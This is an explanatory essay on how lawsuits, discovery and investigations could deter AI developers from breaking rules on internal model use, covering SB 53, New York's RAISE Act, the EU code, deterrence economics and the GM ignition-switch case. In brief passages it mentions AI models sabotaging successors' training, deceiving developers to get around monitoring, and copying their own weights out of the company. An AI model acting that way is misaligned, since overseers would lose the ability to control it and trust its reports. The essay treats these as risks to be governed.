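# Enforcing rules on internal AI use after the fact, through lawsuits and incident investigations

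## What rules apply to AI used only inside the company, and why are breaches hard to see?

Companies that build advanced AI models usually use them internally first. Staff use a new model to write software, run experiments and carry out tests, often for weeks or months before the public can use it, and some models never go on sale. California, New York and the European Union have all written rules that bear on this internal use, and the larger developers have published their own safety commitments. Hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it follows these rules and commitments. But a lawsuit or official investigation can later force the company to hand over its records, and a company that expects this may be less likely to break a rule. The strength of this deterrent depends partly on what the rules require and who could notice a breach.

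### What counts as internal use

Internal use is a developer's use of its own AI model inside the company, for example to write code, do research or run tests, whether or not the company ever releases the model. An internal-use rule is a legal duty or published company commitment that limits such use or sets conditions on it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) used a narrower definition of internal use, counting only systems available exclusively to their developer. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) dropped the exclusivity condition, because a model that customers can also buy may be doing safety-critical work inside the company. The broader definition fits the American statutes better, since they cover internal use of both released and unreleased models.

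One familiar internal use of AI is the coding agent, a model that reads and edits files and runs commands with little supervision. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI generates about 90 percent of the company's internal code. Companies also use models to help build other models. OpenAI has disclosed that its research team used its coding system, Codex, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

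Companies also test models that nobody outside has seen. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic used an early version internally from February 24, 2026, and announced the model on April 7. One test used a "helpful-only" version, which lacked the training that makes a public model refuse dangerous requests. The company measured how much this version helped people with virology protocols, compared with people using an older model or no AI.

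These uses are riskier than a public chatbot because the model often runs with fewer safeguards and may have access to things customers can't reach, such as training infrastructure, security controls and the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Delaney and colleagues worry about employees who misuse that access and about models that misbehave on their own, for instance by sabotaging the training of their successors.

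### What the rules require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes the most direct legal duties and has been in force since January 2026. Its main obligations apply to "large frontier developers," meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and how it reviews its risk assessments before deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally." Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a specified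 kind, such as a cyberattack without human oversight.

Delaney and colleagues point out that the law sets no minimum standard for the plan itself. The company writes its own rules, and the state then holds the company to them. A careful developer that makes precise commitments is therefore easier to find in breach than one that makes vague ones.

Companies must send two kinds of report to California's Office of Emergency Services. The first summarizes any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use and is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company specifies. The second covers any "critical safety incident" and is due within 15 days of discovery, but if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of such an incident is narrow and does not include a company's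 breach of its own framework. It covers tampering with or theft of model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The only other incident it covers, and the only one that can occur before anyone is harmed, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

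SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. Each of these violations carries a penalty of at most $1 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum penalty is about 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the "large" class.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly a copy of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under that version, contained in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million after a first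 violation. An earlier version set them at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Before operating a frontier model in New York, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which will at least give the state a list of developers to monitor.

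The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not state outright whether it covers models used only internally. Kwon and Casper think it covers most of them, though nobody has yet tested that reading. They reason that a company normally has to build a model into a larger system before its staff can use it, and that the Act can treat this step as placing the model on the market.

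A voluntary code of practice fills in the detail. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories, with xAI signing only the safety chapter. That chapter, in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), commits signatories to describe how they have used a model, including to develop or evaluate other models. This description goes in a report due by the time the model goes on the market. On the ordinary meaning of those words, the report never falls due for a model used only inside the company.

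The code's incident rules are broader than the American ones. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day category includes a model copying its own weights out of the company, even if no one is injured. The Commission's powers to request information and demand access to models were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

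Most of this paperwork is confidential. The public can read the American frameworks, with redactions for trade secrets and security, and the reports that accompany a model's release. In both California and New York, the summaries of internal-use risk and the incident reports are exempt from public-records requests. California will publish only anonymized totals of incidents, once a year from January 2027, and New York will do the same from 2028. In Europe, the AI Act's confidentiality rules cover information that companies send to the Commission's AI Office, and signatories publish summaries only where managing the risk requires it. Someone injured by a model in internal use could therefore ask either state for the company's incident reports and risk summaries and receive neither. However, the exemptions apply only to requests made to the state, not to the copies that the company keeps.

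### Why an outsider cannot see a breach

When a company sells a product that misbehaves, customers complain, researchers test it, reporters write about it and competitors analyze it. Internal use produces none of these signals. Kwon and Casper treat this as central to what they call information asymmetry, meaning that regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, what those systems can do or how staff use them. Regulators rely on the company's own summaries, and neither American statute gives the state the underlying test data or a way to check the summaries against it.

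An agency could often demand more information, but it would have to know what to ask for. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which the regulator lacks the facts that would justify a demand for records. They contrast this with nuclear power, where federal inspectors work on site with live monitoring data. New York's registration rule only partly solves the problem, since it identifies the developers but not the models they run.

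Kwon and Casper identify two further gaps that make breaches hard to recognize even for someone who has the documents. Neither American statute defines "extensively," so it is unclear when experimenting with a new model becomes use that requires a review. An assessment also describes a model on one date, while the model keeps changing. They imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it and connects it to new tools every day through February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company owes no new disclosure if its own criteria class each change as minor.

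Companies sometimes invite outsiders to examine their internal AI systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that outside reviewers can find problems a company has missed. It is weaker evidence that they would uncover breaches, because Anthropic chose to allow the review, and a company with something to hide doesn't have to.

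### One breach, followed through

Suppose a developer promises in its published framework not to give a new model write access to the company's training code until the safety team has finished a sabotage assessment, which tests whether the model would secretly damage the work. In early February a new model is ready, but the assessment is six weeks late. The model is very good at fixing training failures, and an engineering manager facing a deadline gives it write access and permission to launch training runs. The safety team finishes the assessment in late March and finds nothing alarming.

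The company has broken its framework, a violation that carries a penalty of up to $1 million in California. Nobody outside the company is notified. No 15-day report is due, because there was no critical safety incident. The next summary to the Office of Emergency Services will give the result of the assessment, but SB 53 does not require it to include the date the model got its permissions. On a literal reading, a company that never did the assessment would have nothing to summarize, because the duty covers "any assessment". If the company later releases the model, it will publish a report describing the assessment and the steps it took under the framework. An omission there could be a second violation, for making a misleading statement, but only someone able to compare the report with the access records would spot it.

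Only a few people know: the manager, the engineers who work alongside the model, the safety staff whose deadline slipped, and perhaps a security analyst who reads the access logs. California's SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who report a violation to the Attorney General, but its special protections cover only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes the safety team but probably not the engineers, who would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Morrison Foerster notes that New York's Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. The safety staff may also see little reason to risk reporting, since the test showed no problems.

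The only records left are a log entry, some messages about the deadline and the date on the assessment, and even these may not last. According to a recital to the EU code, information about the lead-up to an incident "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before the company knows anything has happened.

### How it could surface later

If the same model causes harm in May, say by damaging another company's systems, the victim could sue for compensation. In discovery, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath, so the victim could obtain those few records, the access log and the messages. The victim could not sue under the AI statutes, because New York's expressly creates no private right to sue and only the Attorney General can seek penalties under California's. But both statutes leave existing legal remedies in place, and a plaintiff suing for negligence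 could cite the broken promise as a sign of carelessness. New York's Act also preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

A state attorney general, a federal agency or an accident investigator can open an official investigation without an injured plaintiff. Some agencies can also issue a civil investigative demand, which compels the recipient to provide documents or testimony before any lawsuit is filed. Investigators still need a reason to look, and in the example they would have none before May unless an employee talked.

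Shareholders can also take action if the breach costs the company money. Under Delaware law, which governs many American corporations, an investor can first make a books-and-records demand to inspect certain company records. The investor can then bring an oversight claim, which alleges that directors in bad faith failed to monitor a central risk. A lesser-known part of SB 53 could matter here. It requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns and to share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. If one of the safety staff had used that channel in February, the board might have learned of the missed assessment by the end of spring.

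## When does the prospect of later exposure change what a firm does now?

The engineering manager in the February example broke the company's framework to save time, and nobody outside noticed. If the company had expected a court to read the access log one day, it might have held the AI model back. A standard economic model helps show when that expectation would be strong enough to have that effect.

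### Becker's test

The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, treated breaking the law as a choice like any other. People offend if they expect to do better that way than by spending the same time and resources on something else. Becker meant this to cover every kind of violation, including tax evasion and white-collar crime. He wrote the expected utility of an offense as

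EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offense, p is the probability of conviction, f is the punishment converted into money, and U is the value the offender places on a given income. For a company that cares only about its average return, the formula implies that a breach pays if Y is greater than p × f.

The penalties in the AI statutes hardly matter compared with what a company could gain by breaking the rules. If a month's head start on a competitor is worth $20 million, a company that breaks the rules to get it still ends up $19 million ahead, even if it is certain to pay SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million. Any real deterrent has to come from larger sums, such as the damages a court might award after a serious accident, but a company is much less likely to have to pay those.

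In Becker's model, a large enough penalty can deter offenders even when they are unlikely to be caught. To someone indifferent to risk, a 1 percent chance of a $100 million fine is as bad as a 10 percent chance of a $10 million fine. Becker concluded that the best policy for such offenders would be to catch very few and fine them enormously, because catching offenders is expensive and collecting fines is cheap. Enforcement through lawsuits comes close to that policy. The state pays for no inspectors, and the rare breach that surfaces has to cost the firm enough to make up for those that go undetected.

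Becker showed that people who dislike risk respond more to a given percentage increase in punishment than to the same percentage increase in the chance of conviction, while people who like risk do the opposite. A company whose investors have many other holdings is probably close to indifferent to risk, and the calculations below treat it as indifferent.

### The exposure chain

Several events must all happen before the company pays anything for a hidden breach. These events make up the exposure chain, and p is the product of their probabilities. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and each is conditional on the events above it having happened.

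| Event | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The breach leads to harm | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Someone traces the harm to the company | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| A lawsuit gets as far as discovery | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| The decisive record still exists | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| The court holds the company liable | 0.7 | 0.0021 |

Most of these steps have at least even odds, yet the company pays in only about one breach in 480. If the award is $5 billion, the expected cost is 0.0021 × $5 billion, or $10.5 million. Any payment would also come years later. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a dollar due in six years is worth about 56 cents today, which reduces the expected cost to about $5.9 million. If the company gains $20 million from the breach, it can still expect to profit.

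Better record-keeping alone would not deter this breach. If the chance that the record survives rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the expected cost nearly doubles to about $11.3 million in today's money, well short of $20 million. Deterrence would require the chance of liability once harm has occurred to rise from 10.5 percent to about 35 percent. Several moderate improvements together could achieve this. If the chance of record survival were 0.95, of tracing 0.9 and of reaching discovery 0.7, the expected cost would be about $23.6 million, and the company would do better to wait for the assessment.

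The example is crude, and it may understate both the expected cost of exposure and the value of a month's lead. It counts a case that settles before discovery as costing nothing, though the company would usually pay something. An accident that does $5 billion in damage will also attract more investigators and better-funded plaintiffs than a small one, so tracing and discovery may both be more likely than the table shows. The $20 million figure for a month's lead may be far too low. A developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in more than $800 million a month, and a lead that wins even a small share of that would outweigh every expected cost calculated so far.

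### Multiplying the damages

If most wrongdoers escape liability, courts can still deter wrongdoing by awarding larger damages against those they hold liable. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter harm, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's loss) if, and only if, an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability for harm it caused. The total award should equal the harm divided by the probability of being held liable.

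A court should divide the harm by the probability of liability *once harm has occurred*, which in the example is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.105. This leaves out the 0.02 chance that the breach causes harm, because a company whose breach harms nobody has no damages to pay. Dividing $5 billion by 0.105 gives a total award of about $47.6 billion. Before discounting, the company's expected cost is then $100 million, equal to the expected harm from its breach (0.02 × $5 billion). In today's money that is about $56 million, easily enough to deter. If the court instead divided by 0.0021 (0.02 × 0.105), the company would expect to pay 50 times the expected harm, and companies might then avoid risks well worth taking.

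American courts do not follow this formula, and generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. Calandrillo (2012) objects that this restriction has no economic justification, because a defendant that has escaped liability before should pay extra even if its conduct was not outrageous, and outrage alone is a poor reason for an enormous award. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will be constitutional, and that the limit may be an equal amount where the compensation is already substantial. Punitive damages equal to the compensation would bring the total here to $10 billion and the expected cost to about $11.9 million in today's money, so the breach would still be profitable. Even if a court awarded $47.6 billion, the company might be unable to pay it.

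To set a damages multiplier, the court would also need to know how often companies escape liability, which is hard to measure because the escapes are by definition cases nobody has brought. Craswell's *Deterrence and Damages* notes that a defendant's chance of punishment usually falls as its behavior improves, so a multiplier based on each defendant's own chance deters differently from one based on the average for all defendants.

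The choice between a fixed multiplier and one based on each company's own chance of punishment matters even more when a company lowers that chance by hiding evidence. Suppose it deletes its logs early and so halves the chance that the decisive record survives. Under a fixed multiplier of 9.5, its expected cost also halves. If the court instead based the multiplier on that company's own chance of punishment, the multiplier would double and the company would gain nothing from the deletion. But the court would have to know about the deletion policy and how much difference it made.

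### Deterring harm and deterring the breach

An internal-use rule requires a company to do something, such as finish an assessment, but a damages suit makes it pay only for harm. The threat of a suit therefore gives the company a reason to comply only to the extent that complying reduces the damages it expects to pay. If a breach could never hurt anyone, the company would expect to pay nothing, however clear the violation.

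How much the prospect of later liability changes what a firm does now depends on the kind of liability. Under negligence, the dominant rule for accidents, the injurer pays only if it took less care than the court requires. Under strict liability, which courts mostly reserve for especially dangerous activities such as using explosives, the injurer pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic theory, shows that both rules lead injurers to take the right amount of care in a simple model, but they give a company quite different reasons to follow its own framework.

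Suppose the sabotage assessment would have lowered the chance of harm from 0.02 to 0.015. Under strict liability, the company would pay for an accident either way, so skipping the assessment adds only the liability from the extra 0.005, about $1.5 million in today's money with the other numbers unchanged. Under negligence, a company that does the assessment and follows its results might owe nothing, while one that skips it faces the whole $5.9 million. The worked example assumed this second case. So if courts treat a company's published framework as the standard of care, a small departure from it becomes much more expensive.

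However, a negligence case needs evidence of what the company did. Shavell points out that a court can't include a precaution in the standard of care if it can't observe whether the injurer took it. Without the log showing when the model got write access, a jury would see an accident and a finished assessment, and might well conclude that the company had been careful. Under strict liability, the plaintiff still has to prove who caused the harm, but not that the company missed the deadline. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a rule between negligence and strict liability. Courts can already use the "malfunction doctrine" to infer that a product was defective from the way it failed, and Ramakrishnan would bring a similar doctrine into negligence for AI models. A plaintiff could then rely more on the model's behavior and less on the company's files,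 so losing a log would protect the company less.

Companies can also respond to the threat of a suit without obeying the rule. One company might give a model access before the required assessment but have an engineer approve every change it makes, which could prevent as much harm as the assessment would have. Another might add no safeguards and keep its logs for a shorter time. Both responses reduce expected damages, but only the engineer's review makes anyone safer.

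A related problem arises with harms so large that no company could compensate the victims. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil accepts that liability could push companies to eliminate small accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much about a catastrophe. The paper's proposal therefore allows extra punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This limit is sensible in principle, but a court applying it would have to estimate how much a given precaution would have reduced the risk of an event that has never happened, and experts would probably disagree widely about that.

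### Liability or regulation in advance

If damages deter this unevenly, a government could instead set rules in advance and punish companies that break them, whether or not anyone is hurt. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) identified four factors that determine which approach works better: who knows more about the risk, whether whoever causes the harm can pay for all of it, whether they might escape a suit, and how much each system costs to run.

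Liability has an advantage over regulation for internal AI use because the developer knows its model's abilities and permissions better than any official does. A regulator working from the company's own summaries could easily demand a useless precaution or miss an important one, while the threat of damages leaves the choice of precautions to the company. Liability is also cheaper to run, because courts and lawyers have work to do only after someone is harmed. This cost argument is weaker here than usual, since only a few companies are large frontier developers and inspecting them all would cost little compared with the damage a serious accident could do.

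The other two factors favor regulation. In the worked example, a company that causes $5 billion in harm escapes liability about nine times in ten. And the accidents that SB 53 is meant to prevent could cost more than some developers are worth. Shavell thought these two problems help explain why governments regulate major hazards to health and the environment but leave ordinary accidents mostly to the courts. By that reasoning, governments should also regulate the most dangerous internal uses of AI.

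But the comparison works best when officials can check whether people obey. Shavell's 2005 survey uses the example of a rule on the height of factory smokestacks, which an inspector can easily check. A rule about which permissions a model had in February is much harder to check, and neither California nor New York has provided for routine inspections. Their laws set duties in advance, as regulation does, but rely mostly on later exposure to make companies comply. A company that discounts a distant lawsuit will also discount a distant penalty, and the penalty is thousands of times smaller.

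The rules can still make lawsuits stronger. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that using liability and regulation together is generally better than using either alone, since regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Internal-use rules add a benefit that the model doesn't include. In the exposure chain, the published promises and required assessments make it more likely that a useful record exists and that a court finds the company careless.

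Rules can also limit how much a company uses a model, which negligence liability does poorly. As Shavell explains in his survey, an injurer that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to cut back on the activity. A developer might check its model properly and still run thousands of copies where a few hundred would be much safer. A framework could cap the number of copies directly.

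Scholars of AI law disagree about whether lawsuits or regulation should lead. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung have argued that lawsuits should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Weil replies that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people without bearing the cost. The worked example supports Weil's account of the problem but gives little reason for confidence in the remedy. The breach creates $100 million of expected harm, but the threat of ordinary damages makes the company bear only $10.5 million of it, before discounting. Liability alone would solve the problem only if exposure were much more likely or awards were much larger.

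### The people who decide

So far we have treated the company as a single decision-maker with one set of incentives. In practice, an engineering manager gave the model write access, and that manager has different incentives from the company.

Suppose the manager expects a $100,000 bonus for meeting the deadline and would lose $5 million in future earnings if the breach became public. The manager could suffer that loss even if the company were never found liable, because embarrassing messages can come out in discovery. The relevant probability is therefore 0.003, the running product before the last step in the table. The expected personal loss is $15,000, and it may be lower still because the lawsuit could come six years later, when the manager may have sold the stock and changed jobs or retired. If anything, the prospect of exposure deters this manager even less than it deters the company.

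A company that did fear a lawsuit could change these odds. Shavell explains in his survey that making employers pay for harm their employees cause gives them a reason to train and supervise those employees. If an internal audit had a 10 percent chance of catching the breach within the year, and the manager would then forfeit $1.5 million in unvested stock, the expected loss would be $150,000 and the bonus would no longer justify the breach. Permissions, audits and pay are probably the main way a remote threat to a company could influence the people who use its models. But in the worked example the company gains from the breach, so it has little reason to pay for the audit.

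Some people inside the company have more to lose than to gain from a breach. A member of the safety team may get no bonus for an early start but would still have to explain the late assessment under oath. Directors may worry about shareholders suing them personally. Managers are likely to dislike risk more than investors do, since most of their income depends on one employer. Becker's model implies that a harsh but unlikely punishment deters risk-averse people more than the expected loss alone would. Personal penalties would strengthen the effect. Shavell notes that someone willing to risk their assets may still take care for fear of prison. However, SB 53's penalties fall on the developer, and companies commonly pay their employees' legal costs.

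All these calculations assume that people know the odds, but nobody at the company could know that the chance of paying is 0.0021. They would have to guess, and people are bad at guessing small probabilities. In experiments, people often give a rare event too much weight when they are told its odds, and too little when they learn about it from experience, because most of them haven't seen it happen. So an engineer who has shipped 10 models early without trouble may underweight the risk, while executives who have just heard their lawyers describe a competitor's $5 billion trial may overweight it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a paper on insuring frontier AI, argues that such biases are strongest for catastrophic accidents, and that competition also distorts companies' decisions about safety.

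A fairly small misjudgment of the chance of paying would change the decision. With a $5 billion award due in six years, the company should wait for the assessment if it puts that chance above about 0.7 percent. The true chance in the example is only about 0.2 percent, but executives who guessed 1 percent would expect to lose about $28 million and would hold the model back. Managers who treated the chance as zero would go ahead, even if better record-keeping doubled the true chance without their noticing.

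## What can discovery in a damages suit bring out?

A company loses little from a hidden breach unless an injured outsider can obtain the company's records and persuade a court that they matter. American courts give plaintiffs unusually wide access to a defendant's files, and most of the largest AI developers are based in the United States.

### How a broken rule becomes evidence

To win damages for negligence, a plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Evidence that a rule on internal AI use was broken can help prove the lack of care.

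Many states treat an unexcused breach of a safety statute as negligence in itself, a doctrine called negligence per se. In California, the breach creates a presumption of negligence, which the company can rebut by showing that it acted as a reasonable person trying to obey the law would have. The plaintiff must belong to the group the statute protects and must have suffered the kind of harm that legislators wanted to prevent. The early write access in February breached SB 53 as well as the company's framework. But SB 53's framework duties concern catastrophic risk, so a business that lost $3 million when the model damaged its servers would have to argue that legislators also wanted to prevent smaller accidents.

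The plaintiff can also use the framework without relying on the statute. A company's own safety rules are usually admissible as evidence of what reasonable care required. The California Supreme Court took this view of a police department's driving rules in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968). But such rules do not fix the legal standard, because a company that promised more than the law required would then be worse off than one that promised nothing.

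Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Catastrophic Liability* that voluntary AI standards already carry weight in American negligence law, because courts ask what is reasonable and not only what is common. They cite a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none either, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. By the same reasoning, a developer could not excuse skipping an assessment just by showing that its competitors skip it too.

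Evidence that the company knew about a risk can also support punitive damages. In California, the plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. The company's files are often the only proof of what it knew. A framework that requires a sabotage assessment before write access shows, at the least, that someone at the company had thought about sabotage. But a corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorized or approved the misconduct, and an engineering manager who runs one team may not be senior enough. A message in which a vice president agreed to the early start could therefore help the plaintiff more than the access log.

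Causation would be the hardest thing to prove in the February example. The late assessment found nothing alarming, so the company would argue that the model would have had write access by May anyway. The plaintiff would then have to show that something the model did in the six weeks before the assessment was finished, such as changing the training code, led to the damage in May. The access log is enough to prove the breach, but the plaintiff could prove this connection only with a detailed record of the model's actions.

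### From complaint to unsealing

A suit starts with a complaint, which sets out what the defendant allegedly did. In federal court, the complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the plaintiff has to find those facts without discovery. A plaintiff can allege some things "on information and belief," meaning that it has reason to think them true but can't yet prove them. The business with the damaged servers would know what happened to its own machines but probably nothing about the late assessment, so its complaint would have to make a plausible claim without mentioning the assessment.

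The company will then usually file a motion to dismiss. The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The company can also argue that the case belongs in a different court. Judges often postpone discovery until they have ruled, so a company that wins the motion may never have to hand over its files.

If the case survives, each side requests documents from the other. In federal court, these requests can cover anything relevant to a claim or defense, as long as they are proportional to the needs of the case. The plaintiff in the February example would ask for the access logs, drafts of the assessment, messages about the deadline and records of what the model did. The company could withhold privileged communications with its lawyers, and it may already have deleted other records.

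AI developers have fought such requests hard. In the copyright suits that news organizations and authors brought against OpenAI, a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations. According to the National Law Review (2026), OpenAI wanted to hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' works. In a December 2025 filing, OpenAI (2025) called the order "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court and argued that it was highly disproportionate. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026.

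Another request in the copyright litigation came closer to covering internal use. In December 2024, authors asked a California federal judge to make OpenAI produce documents about models still in development, according to Law360's *Tremblay et al v. OpenAI, Inc. et al*. OpenAI replied that this would be burdensome and that the documents were irrelevant. The relevance objection is reasonable in a dispute about how the company trained its existing products, but it would be much weaker if an unreleased model had caused the damage.

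Lawyers also take depositions, in which they question witnesses under oath before trial. Federal rules normally allow each side 10 depositions of up to seven hours. The plaintiff can also list topics and require the company to send someone to testify about them on its behalf. That person must first find out what the company knows about those topics. In a deposition, the engineering manager would have to explain the February decision to a lawyer who had already read the messages about it.

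Very little of what discovery brings out reaches the public at first. The two sides commonly agree on a protective order, which lets each mark its own documents as confidential and keeps those documents from the public. A developer could plausibly mark almost everything about an unreleased model, including its abilities, permissions and the security around it. The plaintiff's lawyers could read the documents but could not give them to a reporter, and could send them to a regulator only if the order allowed it.

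Only about 1 percent of federal civil cases reach trial, where witnesses testify in open court. Many of the rest settle, often on terms that require both sides to keep quiet and the plaintiff's lawyers to return or destroy the company's documents. The company has paid for that accident, but the next victim has to start a case without the evidence the first one gathered.

The public can more easily obtain documents filed with the court, because Americans have a general right to inspect court records. In California's federal courts, a party that wants to seal a filing about the merits of the case must give compelling reasons, such as protecting a trade secret. Judges do not always accept a developer's view of what is sensitive. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Shield 'Sensitive' Files From Public Eye in IP Suit* (2025) reported that in July 2025 a magistrate judge in New York refused to seal parts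 of filings about ChatGPT's training methods, which OpenAI had described as a data security threat. Documents that neither side files usually stay with the lawyers.

### General Motors and the unchanged part number

Brooke Melton, a 29-year-old nurse, died in Georgia in March 2010 when her 2005 Chevrolet Cobalt crashed. Her parents sued General Motors (GM) the following year. A mechanic working with their lawyer, Lance Cooper, at first suspected the power steering, because GM had just recalled Cobalts for a steering fault. Data from the car's airbag module ruled that out and pointed to the ignition switch. If the key slips from "run" to "accessory" while the car is moving, the engine stalls, the driver loses power steering and power brakes, and the airbags may not inflate.

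Cooper brought in Mark Hood, an engineer at McSwain Engineering. Hood told the National Society of Professional Engineers that a switch from a 2005 Cobalt took less force to turn than a replacement bought from a dealer. The difference came from a spring and a small plunger that hold the key in position. McSwain Engineering (2014) measured the plunger's height as 3.71 millimeters in a 2006 Cobalt and 5.08 in a 2008 model, and a congressional committee later published the measurements. Hood also found that GM had apparently made the change without giving the switch a new part number, according to NBC News' *GM Changed Ignition Part Without Telling Drivers, Regulators*. Anyone relying on the part number would have thought the old and new switches were identical.

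Cooper took depositions in 2013. Ray DeGiorgio, the GM engineer responsible for the switch, testified that he was unaware of any such change, according to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), but he had approved it in 2006.

GM recalled the first cars in February 2014 and hired the lawyer Anton Valukas to find out why it had taken so long. His team interviewed more than 230 witnesses and collected more than 41 million documents. Valukas (2014) told the US Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* that DeGiorgio alone had approved a switch far below GM's own specification, and later concealed the repair by keeping the part number. For years GM's investigators could not understand why crash data improved so sharply after the 2007 models, partly because DeGiorgio told them, too, that he had never changed the switch.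 They learned that he had only when the Meltons' expert took the switches apart, and GM then took another 10 months to order a recall.

GM later admitted many of the details in an agreement attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Early versions of the switch repeatedly failed the supplier's tests in 2001 and 2002, but DeGiorgio wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell" and let production go ahead. In 2005 GM rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. That year a manager also kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers to avoid attracting the attention of the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But an engineer's note in GM's files from March 2007 did mention the stronger plunger, so GM's investigators could have found the answer six years before Hood did.

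The case gives little reason to hope that the fear of lawsuits will make companies act early. In 2005 GM's engineers thought a stalling car was an inconvenience and did not realize that the airbags would fail, so they saw little risk of liability. By 2011 staff could see a pattern of airbag failures. Outside lawyers warned GM that it might owe punitive damages for having done nothing for so long, but Valukas found that the company still showed no urgency. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, a fatal crash in Tennessee raised the prospect of punitive damages, and GM settled that case three months later. The threat persuaded GM to settle, but it did not recall the cars until years later.

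Estimates of the death toll vary widely. In its agreement with prosecutors, GM acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have kept the front airbags from inflating. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) reports that GM's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 serious injuries. The Associated Press' *GM Reaches Deal With Feds Over Ignition Switch Issue* puts the death toll at 169 or more.

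GM's change to the switch stayed hidden from April 2006 until 2013, and the recall came almost 12 years after DeGiorgio approved the original switch. Drivers and reporters had noticed the stalling by 2005, but outsiders did not know that GM had fixed the switch in new cars and not in those already on the road.

In September 2015 GM forfeited $900 million, admitted that it had misled its regulator and customers, and accepted an independent monitor. In return, prosecutors agreed to defer criminal charges for three years. GM announced the same day that it would spend $575 million to settle most of the civil suits, and its compensation fund had already paid out hundreds of millions more. NHTSA had earlier fined GM only $35 million, the most the law then allowed, for reporting the defect late. Congress had attached no criminal penalty to late reporting, so prosecutors charged the company with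 concealment and wire fraud. They charged no employees at the time.

Plaintiffs who settle can sometimes sue again if someone lied under oath to get the settlement. The Meltons settled with GM in September 2013, reportedly for $5 million, before the recall revealed how much the company had known. They sued again in May 2014. In the new complaint, which the law firm Beasley Allen (2014) published, they alleged that GM had learned of the stalling during tests in 2001.

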